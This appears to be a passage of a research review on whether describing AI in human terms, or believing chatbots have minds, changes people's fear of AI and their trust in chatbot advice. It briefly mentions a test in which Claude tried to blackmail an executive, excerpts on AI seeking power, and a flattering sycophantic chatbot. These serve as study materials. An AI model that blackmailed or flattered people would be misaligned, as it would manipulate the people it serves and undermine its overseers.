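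In Reani and colleagues' regressions, anthropomorphism was associated with higher perceived risk overall, but the effect was tiny. Age, gender, education and income together explained 2.3 percent of the variation in perceived risk, and adding humanlikeness raised this to 3.0 percent. The paper concludes that anthropomorphism reduces risk perception through trust, but that describes only one of the two paths that make up the overall effect.

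There are two better reasons for caution. The direct path was not significant in a structural equation model, which estimates all the relationships at once. And although the researchers randomly assigned the eight designs, the designs made no significant difference to trust. Trust was instead correlated with how humanlike each participant found the adviser, which depended mostly on the participant. People who enjoy talking to chatbots may have rated both humanlikeness and trust highly, in which case the link between the two is another correlation with a common cause. The study shows how opposite paths can add up, but it can't establish that either is causal.

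Opposing effects could also help explain why autonomy made so little difference in the Corion experiments. An assistant that acts on its own may seem harder to control but also more capable. If seeming more capable reassured some participants, the experiments would have measured only the net effect, even with random assignment. Measuring how much participants trusted Corion, and how dangerous they thought Corion itself was, would have made it possible to test this explanation.

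### How much fear can belief explain?

People who believe some AI is already sentient could account for less than half of the public's fear of extinction from AI, whether or not one belief causes the other. In the 2023 AIMS data, 48 percent of US adults agreed that AI is a likely cause of human extinction, while about 20 percent thought that some AI was already sentient. Even if everyone in the second group feared extinction, they would make up only about 20 of the 48 percentage points. The other 28 or so would have to come from people who did not say that sentient AI exists.

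This is a minimum. If only half of the believers feared extinction, 38 percentage points would come from everyone else. The minimum itself rises to 38 points if we count as believers only the 10 percent of people who thought in 2023 that ChatGPT in particular was sentient.

The subtraction is valid only if both percentages are shares of the same group, and they may not be. In AIMS reports, agreement is a share of the people who expressed an opinion, while "yes", "no" and "not sure" are shares of everybody. If one in ten people had no opinion about extinction, the 48 percent would be about 43 percent of all adults, and the minimum would fall from 28 points to 23. It would reach zero only if 58 percent of people had no opinion. Sampling error could move the minimum another 4 or 5 points in either direction, which would also leave it well above zero.

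How belief is defined matters more. Across the 2021 and 2023 surveys, 39 percent of people were not sure whether sentient AI exists. Together with those who said yes, they made up 58 percent of the public, more than the 48 percent who feared extinction. So on these figures, everyone who feared extinction could have at least suspected that some AI was sentient. The 28 points come from people without a definite belief that sentient AI exists, and some of them may have suspected that it does.

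The subtraction also doesn't show that believing in sentient AI has little effect on fear. If all the believers feared extinction, 35 percent of everyone else would fear it too (28 out of 80). If none of the believers did, 60 percent of everyone else would (48 out of 80). Both cases fit the two headline figures, so finding the actual rates requires knowing how the same people answered both questions.

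The same calculation works for newer polls about fear of AI. In late 2024, 17 percent of Americans told AIMS that sentient AI exists. If that share had not risen by 2026, and 60 percent of adults in a poll that year were concerned that AI threatens human survival, at least 43 of those 60 points would come from people who don't believe sentient AI exists. Believers could account for all of the concern only if their share had more than tripled in under two years. But people reasonably worry about disasters they think are unlikely, so if 48 percent thought extinction likely in one poll and 60 percent were concerned about it in a later one, that would not show that fear had grown.

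All of these figures concern sentience, which seems to frighten people less than the idea that AI has goals of its own. There is no comparable percentage for how many Americans think AI has such goals. Some of the people behind the 28 points may think it does, and others may fear AI even though they think it has no mind at all.

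## Does describing AI in human terms change how risky people think it is?

Describing AI in human terms seems to make little immediate difference to how risky people think it is. In the most direct experiment, people who read articles saying that AI "thinks" had much the same opinions afterward as people who read the same articles without such words. But the experiment was inconclusive on whether human terms in articles about LLMs make people more afraid of losing control of AI.

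### What the critics say

Journalists, companies and researchers often write that AI thinks, wants, learns and hallucinates. Placani (2024) argues in *Anthropomorphism in AI* that such language exaggerates what AI can do and distorts judgments about its moral status, its responsibility and how far to trust it. The Ethics Blog (2020) describes a similar argument by Salles, Evers and Farisco, who think that human terms for AI inherently carry exaggerated hopes. The linguist Emily Bender objects to "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, because it suggests that the chatbot perceives things.

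Critics expect describing AI in human terms to cause several kinds of harm. Someone who reads that a program "understands" medicine may follow its bad advice. A loan applicant who reads that a program "decided" to reject her application may blame the program rather than the bank. Such descriptions may also make people fear for their jobs. The critics therefore predict both more hype and more fear, which are compatible because both could come from overestimating what AI can do.

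An inaccurate word doesn't necessarily mislead anyone. People say that the sun rises without believing that it goes around the Earth. Even if the critics are right that "thinks" is inaccurate, only experiments on readers can show whether the word affects them.

### The same articles, with and without "think"

For an experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited 900 Americans with no background in computer science through Prolific. They analysed the answers of the 815 who got at least seven of nine reading comprehension questions right. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three articles, and then answered more questions.

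Some participants read about LLMs, and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films to watch or products to buy. Hou and colleagues edited each set of articles into a human-like version and a machine-like one. In the machine-like version, they used verbs like "processes" instead of "thinks", and described AI as something people use rather than something that acts. In the human-like version of one article, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", which they replaced with "the mechanisms behind them" in the machine-like version.

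A fifth group, of 97 people, read unedited excerpts about the dangers of AI, taken from a paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Anthropic's account of a test in which Claude tried to blackmail an executive. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that one session of reading could change people's opinions at all, because if it couldn't, finding no effect of wording would mean little.

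The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, whether AI will replace workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues turned the answers into 13 outcomes and compared how much each changed after the two versions.

Hou and colleagues reported their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor shows how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another, here "wording makes no difference" and "wording makes some difference". An ordinary significance test that finds nothing, by contrast, leaves it unclear whether there is no effect or the study was too small to find one. If the Bayes factor in favour of no difference is 7, someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 88 percent sure (7 out of 8) that wording makes no difference. A factor of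 1 would leave her at 50 percent. The researchers call factors below 3 inconclusive, above 3 moderate evidence and above 10 strong evidence.

When the researchers combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The evidence was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether people think AI will be as good as human teachers.

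These factors depend on how large the researchers expected any difference to be. On five-point scales, they treated differences of around half a point as quite plausible, which seems like a lot for a change of wording. The data can fit "no difference" better than their hypothesis of a larger difference even if the true difference is a tenth of a point.

### Fear of losing control

The measure closest to perceived danger was how strongly participants believed humans could lose control of AI. They rated their agreement with several statements, including one that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI.

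| Comparison for loss of control | Bayes factor for no difference | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like vs machine-like, both technologies | 7.14 | Moderate |
| Human-like vs machine-like, recommendation systems | 4.88 | Moderate |
| Human-like vs machine-like, LLMs | 1.94 | Inconclusive |
| Before vs after the articles on AI's dangers | 1.47 | Inconclusive |

The result for LLMs is the most relevant to chatbots, but a factor of 1.94 would only move someone from 50 to 66 percent sure that wording makes no difference. Relative to their starting points, people who read the human-like LLM articles ended up about 0.12 points more worried than those who read the machine-like ones. For recommendation systems, the difference was about 0.06 points in the opposite direction. The combined result is close to zero partly because these two differences offset each other, though chance could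 easily explain both differences.

The difference was only 0.12 points, but the published p-value implies an effect size of about 0.17. That is the same as the average effect of autonomy on perceived harm in the Corion experiments, although the two studies measured worry differently. With 337 people reading about LLMs, Hou's experiment had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. So calling a chatbot's processing "thinking" may not affect people's fear of losing control, or it may affect it about as much as telling them that an AI acts on its own.

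The result for the articles on AI's dangers is inconclusive for a different reason, which is that Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading. The earlier statements included the claim that AI can influence people's opinions, which is easy to accept, while the later ones included one about being unable to turn AI off. Agreement fell in all five groups, even among people who had just read about catastrophic risks, probably because the later statements were more extreme. Comparing a group's answers before and after therefore can't show whether the articles worried anyone.

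Comparing the groups with each other avoids this problem, because they all rated the same statements. Agreement fell by an average of 0.72 points among people who read about recommendation systems, 0.35 among those who read about LLMs, and 0.14 among those who read about AI's dangers. So relative to their starting points, people who read about the dangers ended up nearly 0.6 points more worried than those who read about recommendation systems. The articles' topic seems to have mattered several times as much as whether they used human terms.

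The articles on dangers clearly changed some other opinions. Ratings of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points, with a Bayes factor of more than 147,000 in favour of a change. Confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, with a Bayes factor of 37. The questions about testing differed before and after, but the other four groups became more confident, so the change in questions is unlikely to explain the fall.

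Human terms are hard to separate from content, so it would be too simple to conclude that readers respond only to content. The excerpts on dangers described AI systems drifting from their goals, seeking power and blackmailing people, which suggested that AI might act on goals of its own. An editor could change "Claude threatened an executive" to "the model output a threat to an executive", but most readers would probably be just as alarmed. Similarly, people who read either version of the LLM articles learned that a new model's answers were comparable to those of PhD students, so much of what critics would call hype remained after the editing.

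Hou and colleagues also didn't ask whether participants thought AI had a mind. The human terms may not have changed that belief, or they may have changed it without making people more worried.

A writing task provides a little evidence on this. Participants described a picture of someone chatting with a chatbot, once before and once after reading, and a language model counted the human terms they used. For the LLM articles, the Bayes factor was 18 in favour of no difference between the versions, so reading that LLMs "think" did not lead people to write that way. People used more human terms after reading about AI's dangers. The paper calls this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, which is inconclusive by the paper's own standard, and the second picture differed from the first.

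The result for the LLM articles fits the earlier experiments in which a humanlike metaphor didn't change how much people attributed a mind to AI, but the companion video's direct claims did. Readers may barely notice which verbs an explainer uses.

### Trust and blame

Bender helped run an earlier test of the critics' claim. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people which AI product they would trust more in each of eight invented pairs, such as two personal assistants or two tutors. In each pair, one product chosen at random was described in human terms and the other was not. The human terms presented the product as knowing or deciding things, acting independently, having something like neurons, or telling users things.

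When people chose a product for their own use, they picked the one with the human-like description 51 percent of the time. With nearly 5,000 choices, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the result fits either no preference or a very small one. It is more convincing because one of the researchers is a prominent critic of human terms for AI.

Human terms did seem to make some products more appealing. People preferred the human-like descriptions of recommendation services and personal assistants, though the preference was weaker when the researchers tried a different type of human term. For drones, people preferred the machine-like descriptions in the first study but not in the second. With this many comparisons, a few would look significant by chance.

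Asking people to choose between two products also doesn't measure how much they trust either one. Many participants distrusted both, and one chose a service that recommends hobbies over one that recommends investments because it had "lower stakes". If reading human terms made people trust all AI a little more, including both products, their choices would not show it.

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (2025), Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them about AI that assists drivers. The choice of word made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI when things went wrong, or to how confident they were about using it. People who read about "trustworthy" AI were more likely to agree that AI in cars cares about our well-being. But their guidelines had said that trustworthy AI "should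 care about ethical norms", so they may just have been repeating what they had read.

Some evidence suggests that describing AI in human terms changes whom people hold responsible. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), people assigned more responsibility to an art program when the researchers described it as an artist than when they described it as an artist's tool. Those descriptions changed the program's whole role, which is a bigger difference than changing a few verbs.

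Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested a subtler change in wording. They had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose advice put several people in hospital. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cold remedy. In the other, the program merely generated the recommendation. On average, the students rated Dr. A.I.'s responsibility at 50 out of 100 in the first version and 49 in the second.

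Petersen and Almor nevertheless report that, in a statistical model that took experience with AI into account, students with little experience blamed the program more when they read the first version. In the same model, students who read this version blamed the company less, although their average blame rating for the company was slightly higher (72, compared with 69). These results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them, because they appear only in the model and one runs opposite to the averages. In Hou's experiment, 718 people ranked who was responsible for various harms. The data were 7.3 times as likely if human terms made no difference to the AI's rank as if they did (a Bayes factor of 7.3).

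Machine-like wording isn't necessarily neutral either. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), 862 German adults read an article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The articles emphasised either progress or risks, and described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way.

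In the articles about risks, the machine-like description raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale compared with the plain one. The human-like description raised it by 0.28 points, which was not statistically reliable after correcting for the number of tests. In the articles about progress, neither description made much difference. The experiment shows that a writer can avoid human terms and still make readers trust a chatbot more, which is one of the effects critics hope to prevent. It doesn't show that people prefer neutral language, because "precise" and "objective" are compliments.

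### Metaphors and policy

*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien and a god, and discusses what each might mean for regulation. There is much less evidence on whether these analogies change what the public wants from governments.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports a pilot survey in which 250 people defined AI in their own words, read one of five short definitions, and answered the same questions again. One of the two most effective definitions described AI only as a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data. The other added that AI lacks the awareness or consciousness that humans have. After reading either one, people focused less on AI as sentient, so an explicit denial may not be necessary. But there was no comparison group that read no definition, so people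 may also have changed their answers because they were considering the questions a second time.

The institute then measured support for policies to prevent harm from AI in experiments with 7,867 American adults. The experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023, before and shortly after ChatGPT's release, and their messages were about bias in AI. The results therefore have little bearing on whether people want stricter laws for a machine they think has a mind.

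A short text can change people's views on regulation if it gives them a reason. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. But this is an effect of information, and a metaphor contains much less information than these messages did.

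The most useful metaphors to test next would be ones people already use. According to *UK Compass*, a report on a survey from December 2025, the British public describes AI in terms of brains, machines, monsters and fakes, while politicians talk about journeys, races and war. An experiment could give people the same facts about a chatbot, vary whether it is called a brain, a machine or a monster, and then ask about specific laws.

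### Could small effects add up over years?

Critics can reply that most people read about AI repeatedly. Hou and colleagues accept that human terms might have larger effects over time, and that even small effects could matter when millions of people read them.

How much small effects add up depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose each article makes a reader 0.02 points more worried, and she reads one a week. If the effect never fades, she will be about a full point more worried after a year. If half of it fades each week, the total increase will never exceed 0.04 points.

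People may also have read so many descriptions of AI in human terms that a few more make little difference. In Hou's experiment, 89 percent of participants had used a chatbot, and most had presumably read many times that AI thinks or learns. If years of such language had already shaped the opinions of both groups, a few more pages of it would hardly change how they differed. Human terms could then still have had an effect, but this explanation would also suggest that changing the wording now would not quickly undo it.

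In the AIMS surveys, the share of Americans who think sentient AI exists hardly changed between 2021 and 2024, despite heavy news coverage. This is weak evidence against a large cumulative effect of human terms on that belief. But nobody knows what the share would have been if journalists had avoided those terms, and the surveys can't isolate the effect of wording on fear.

A better test would randomly assign people to see one kind of wording for months. Volunteers could install a browser extension that rewrites news about AI, using human terms for half the volunteers and machine-like terms for the rest. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect size of 0.17, the researchers would need about 1,100 people to complete the study. They would need about 2,600 to detect an effect size of 0.11, like the effect of autonomy in the largest Corion experiment.

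Every month, participants would answer the same questions about whether AI has goals or feelings and how dangerous it is. If the difference between the groups kept growing, that would be good evidence that small effects accumulate. If it appeared in the first month and then stayed level, the effects would be fading about as fast as new ones arrived. The extension couldn't edit television or conversations with friends, so the study would probably underestimate the effect of changing the language everywhere.

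## Do people trust a chatbot more if they think it has a mind?

Psychologists have long expected people to trust a machine more if it seems to have a mind. With chatbots, this appears to depend on which mental qualities people see in them. People who think ChatGPT is intelligent follow its advice more often. People who think it is conscious say they trust it more, but they don't follow its advice more.

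### A car called Iris

The older expectation draws heavily on an experiment with cars. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and the rest had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. Iris's recordings followed much the same script as the experimenter used with drivers of the nameless self-driving car.

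Towards the end, another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers measured how much each driver's heart rate rose, and had students watch videos of the drivers and rate how startled they looked. Iris's drivers stayed calmer than those in the nameless self-driving car, with an effect size of 0.68. They also blamed the car less for the crash. But the two groups didn't differ reliably in how much they said they trusted the car.

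Iris's drivers attributed more of a mind to their car, and Waytz and colleagues thought this explained the extra trust. But the four questions about the car's mind covered its intelligence, its sense of its surroundings, and its ability to foresee events and plan routes. A good driver needs all of these abilities, and none involves pain, joy or consciousness. The experiment suggests that people relax in a car that seems competent, or perhaps in one with a pleasant voice, but it is weak evidence about machines that seem to have feelings.

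Staying calm in a crash is also different from taking advice. For chatbots, behavioural trust usually means how often people act on what the chatbot tells them, and stated trust means what they say about relying on it.

### Colombia or Germany?

Colombatto and colleagues measured both kinds of trust in the 410 Americans who rated ChatGPT on the consciousness slider in 2024. They also answered 40 questions such as "Which country has a larger population: Colombia or Germany?" After each answer, participants saw ChatGPT's choice and could switch to it.

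The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study, which let the researchers control how good it was. It was right 62 percent of the time, and the participants' own first answers were right 63 percent of the time. When the two conflicted, which happened on 39 percent of questions, participants switched answers 58 percent of the time.

People who rated ChatGPT higher on intellectual capacities, such as memory and reasoning, switched more often. Among those who thought it felt almost nothing, each extra 10 points for intelligence went with about 3 percentage points more switching. Among people who thought ChatGPT equally intelligent, those who attributed more feelings to it, such as fear and happiness, tended to switch slightly less. The researchers suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and therefore a poor source of facts.

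Consciousness had a different relationship with each measure of trust:

| Measure of trust in ChatGPT | Correlation with attributed consciousness | Bayes factor for a link |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust in its advice in general | 0.25 | about 44,000 |
| Stated trust in its advice on the countries task | 0.11 | 0.83 (inconclusive) |
| How often people switched to its answer | −0.10 | 0.47 (inconclusive) |

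The last Bayes factor doesn't settle whether people who see consciousness in ChatGPT follow its advice slightly less than others or just as much. The researchers could be much more confident that such people don't follow it more, because the data fitted "no link" about 50 times better than "a positive link".

### Why words and actions differ

People who said they trusted ChatGPT more also switched more often. The correlation with switching was 0.58 for trust on the countries task and 0.41 for general trust. If seeing consciousness in ChatGPT affected switching only by raising general trust, its correlation with switching should have been about 0.10 (0.25 × 0.41). It was actually about −0.10, so something else must have offset the extra trust, unless the difference is due to chance.

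People may be thinking of different kinds of advice when they rate their trust in ChatGPT in general and on the countries task. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is conscious may trust it with a secret or a marital problem, and so say they trust it in general, without thinking it knows much about countries' populations. This would explain why thinking ChatGPT is conscious is less strongly correlated with stated trust on the countries task than with stated trust in general.

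Another explanation is that some people give high ratings to almost everything. This would raise both their consciousness and trust ratings, creating a correlation between the two, but it wouldn't make them switch answers. The study can't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

More frequent users of companion apps such as Replika and Character AI also attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took its advice less often. The researchers measured use on an eight-step scale from never to more than once a day. Each step up went with 4.5 points more consciousness attributed to ChatGPT and 2.3 percentage points less switching to its advice. A weekly user would therefore be expected to rate ChatGPT's consciousness about 22 points higher than someone who had never used such an app, but to take its advice about 12 percentage points less often.

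Once the researchers accounted for companion apps, how often people used ordinary chatbots did not predict consciousness ratings or switching. Several other studies found a link between using chatbots and seeing a mind in them, but this link may come largely from people who use chatbots for company.

Careless answers could produce some of this pattern. Most participants had never used a companion app, and half rated ChatGPT's consciousness at 6 or lower, so someone clicking at random would score unusually high on both app use and perceived consciousness. That person would also switch about half the time, less than the average of 58 percent. The researchers excluded 82 people who failed too many attention checks, but a few careless participants probably passed.

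### What the countries task can't show

The participants and their adviser were about equally accurate, so each was right in about half of their disagreements. Switching to the adviser's answer therefore had no effect on accuracy on average, and it stayed at 63 percent. The task measured how much participants relied on the advice, but not over-reliance, which means following advice that would be better ignored.

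Participants also never learned which answers were right. They switched about as often in the second half of the task as in the first, and those who happened to get better advice didn't follow it more. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people adjusted how much they relied on an AI adviser only when they were told the right answers. Earlier research cited by Colombatto's team suggests that people are slower to lose trust in humanlike agents that make mistakes. A task without feedback couldn't detect that, though it is one of the more worrying ways seeing a mind in a chatbot could affect people.

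The sample also included few people who firmly believed that ChatGPT is conscious, so the study mainly compares people who are sure it isn't with people who are slightly less sure. Someone who is certain that a chatbot loves her may behave quite differently from someone who is only slightly unsure whether it is conscious.

Finally, the results are correlations, and people who think ChatGPT is intelligent may differ from others in many ways, including how well they know the populations of countries. The experiment by Chen's team with the fictitious system Theta helps address this problem, because the companion video made people see more of a mind in LLMs without making them follow Theta more often.

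Two other studies are consistent with this. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of university students, found that perceived expertise and perceived risk best predicted how much the students said they trusted ChatGPT. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), people's general tendency to anthropomorphise had almost no correlation with their reliance on two language models (between −0.04 and 0.02).

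### Warm and humanlike chatbots

Developers choose how a chatbot writes, which can affect what users believe about it. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of research on humanlike design, reports that saying "I" and using emotional language make a chatbot's answers seem more credible and less risky. The same features can backfire when the chatbot fails, because users expected more of it. Most of this research concerns how people rate chatbots, so experiments that also measure what people do are more useful.

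In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some participants saw neutrally worded answers, while others saw the same answers with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis and emotional words throughout, and a friendly offer to keep talking at the end. Everyone could check the answers elsewhere.

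When the chatbot was wrong, people using the warm version had about twice the odds of agreeing with it as people using the neutral one. Someone with a 50 percent chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67 percent chance with the warm one. This is the best evidence that a friendly manner makes people rely too much on a chatbot for facts.

The evidence isn't strong, though. The result was statistically significant for wrong answers (p = 0.030) but not for all answers together (p = 0.077). Yazan and colleagues emphasise the wrong answers, but the estimated effect was nearly the same for right ones, with 1.9 times the odds of agreeing (p = 0.057). If the effect is real, warmth seems to make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it's right or wrong, rather than specifically worse at noticing errors. Participants with the warm chatbot weren't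 reliably less accurate overall, since agreeing more helps when the chatbot is right.

The researchers checked whether the chatbot seemed warm, not whether it seemed to have feelings. People may agree with a chatbot because it is cheerful, without concluding anything about its inner life.

A much larger experiment found no effect of humanlike design on trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The most humanlike version of the chatbot had a human name, wrote informally, varied its response speed, showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

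Participants then received 100 points, worth real money, and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever they sent, and the chatbot decided how much to return. People sent practically the same amount to both versions (effect size 0.002). Across all comparisons between versions, the data fitted "no difference" 12 to 35 times better than "a difference".

This game measures whether people trust a chatbot to be generous rather than to be right, so it should be a good test of whether people trust a chatbot more when it seems to care. But participants read that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, which may have made its friendliness less persuasive.

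The humanlike design also didn't make people rate the chatbot as more conscious, although they found it more humanlike, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effect of design, but much weaker evidence about the effect of believing that a chatbot has a mind. It is unclear what participants meant by "conscious". In an earlier study by the same team, 75 percent of 1,100 people in ten countries rated a chatbot towards the "conscious" end of a five-point scale. Yet when asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. Many talked about how the conversation flowed or how quickly the chatbot replied.

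The average across six countries may hide differences between them. A more humanlike chatbot raised stated trust in Brazil, while one version lowered it in Japan. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested each version on only about 100 people per country, so they treat these results as exploratory.

A third experiment, *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), separated qualities that the other two had combined. Its 115 participants, mostly students, talked to a chatbot whose instructions changed every two exchanges. For half of the participants, the instructions varied the chatbot's warmth and competence. For the others, they varied how well it recognised the user's feelings and how much it seemed to share them.

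| Change from lowest to highest level | Effect on human-likeness (1–7 scale) | Effect on stated trust (1–7 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.3 |
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Recognising the user's feelings | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Seeming to share the user's feelings | +0.5 | No significant effect |

People trusted the chatbot much more when it was competent, although competence didn't make it seem more human. When it seemed to share their feelings, they saw it as more human but didn't trust it more. The effect of competence is partly unsurprising, because the researchers had told the chatbot to do its job badly in the lowest-competence condition. The results for feelings are more informative. Users with a problem seem to want a chatbot to understand that they are upset, without needing it to feel the same way.

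### Advice about one's own life

People may care more about whether an adviser has feelings when they are deciding whether to leave a spouse than when they are guessing the population of Colombia. Colombatto's team make this point, and suggest that the emotions people attribute to a chatbot could matter more than intelligence for advice about relationships or mental health.

Kadambi and colleagues randomly assigned participants to discuss biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. They conclude that personal topics amplified the effects of the chatbot's manner. However, topic explained little of the variation, and no two topics differed reliably after correction for the number of comparisons. The experiment had fewer than 60 people in each half, spread over four topics, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

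People do follow personal advice from chatbots. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about matters such as their health, and 75 percent later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the figure was still 60 percent for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. In the 2023 AIMS survey, only one in ten Americans said ChatGPT was sentient. If the British participants held similar views, most of those who followed the advice didn't think the chatbot could feel anything.

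People may find it easier to confide in something they think has no feelings, because it can't be shocked or bored. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who had spent a week asking a chatbot for advice were about 0.6 standard deviations more comfortable asking it than asking friends or experts. That could be because the chatbot seemed caring, or because it seemed to have no mind.

People who are comfortable with an adviser also don't necessarily follow its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations were about the same in all three groups. Since neither adviser changed what people gave, the experiment can't show which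 one people would follow on a question where they were open to persuasion.

People can also think less of a chatbot and still be influenced by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flatters its users. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them, which the researchers measured by asking people how right they thought they had been in a situation and whether they meant to apologise or make amends.

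The best evidence on emotional language and personal advice comes from a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences, while the least was cold and formal. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday, either about emotional and personal topics or about British politics.

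After a month, people who had talked to relationship-seeking versions of a chatbot scored about 5 points higher out of 100 on belief that AI is conscious and has feelings than people who had talked to versions that deliberately kept their distance. They also scored 2.7 points higher on reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI, acting on its advice and using its information, but they didn't find it any more helpful. So emotional language can slightly increase both people's belief that AI has a mind and their reliance on it. An ordinary chatbot would fall somewhere between the two versions.

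This trial doesn't show that the belief caused the reliance. Participants also grew more attached to relationship-seeking versions and were sadder when conversations ended, and people can act on a chatbot's advice because they are fond of it. Reliance was also self-reported, the kind of measure on which Colombatto's team found that belief in consciousness goes with more trust.

The topic of conversation mattered more than the chatbot's manner. People who discussed emotional and personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics, even though they rated their conversations 4.3 points less helpful. Part of the difference in reliance arises because a chat about a political topic such as tax policy rarely ends with advice that a person could follow.

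Medical advice probably falls between the two kinds of task. A patient needs correct facts, so how intelligent the chatbot seems should matter, but she may also want an adviser who understands how frightened she is. Researchers could test whether believing that a chatbot has feelings affects which advice people follow. The chatbot would give everyone the same medical advice, both sound and unsound, but claim to have feelings to only half of them. Researchers would then check which advice people followed over several weeks.

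### A trusted expert or a friend?

Freire and colleagues worry that people will treat chatbots as they would a friend or a trusted expert. Believing that a chatbot has feelings doesn't seem to make people trust it as an expert. On factual questions, the belief that chatbots are intelligent is more likely to cause over-reliance than the belief that they have feelings, and it is also far more common.

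Believing a chatbot is intelligent is a problem only when the chatbot is less reliable than people think. Participants in the countries task thought they were getting advice from ChatGPT, and the real ChatGPT would presumably have known that Germany has more people than Colombia. Those who switched their answers acted sensibly, given what the researchers had told them.

The worry about friendship is more convincing, because a chatbot can make people rely on it more without making them accept a larger share of its advice. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for advice 10 times a week and follows it three-quarters of the time. If a warmer version leads him to ask 20 times a week and he follows the same share, he will act on twice as much advice, including twice as much bad advice.

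Some evidence supports the first step. People in Schimmelpfennig's experiment wrote more to the humanlike chatbot, even though they didn't trust it with more money. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking versions made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The countries task could not detect this kind of over-reliance, because every participant answered exactly 40 questions.

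## What follows when people insist that a chatbot is only a machine?

People who insist that a chatbot is only a machine don't seem less afraid of AI than other people, although nobody has studied them directly. Some writers think people fear AI because they imagine human drives in software, and that plainer language would calm them. Others think it might calm them too much, because a program without feelings can still be dangerous.

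### Fear as projection

In a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans want to survive and outrank each other because ancestors with those wishes left more descendants. A program has no such ancestors, so on this view it will want power only if someone builds it that way. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly writes in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence means being good at reaching goals and doesn't require having any particular goal.

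Emily Bender is more concerned about whom people blame. In 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in AI development, Bender and three colleagues replied that accountability lies with the builders of AI systems, not with the systems. Bender returned to the subject in 2026 with Nanna Inie and Peter Zukerman, arguing for terms that describe what the software does.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) traces this complaint to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 mocked colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He called such names wishful mnemonics. A programmer who labels a loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he was supposed to demonstrate, and he is likely to fool himself before he fools anyone else.

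If the argument is right, dropping mental language should make people less afraid and lead them to hold companies responsible. The experiment by Hou's team gives little support to either prediction, since replacing human terms in articles hardly changed readers' fears or whom they blamed.

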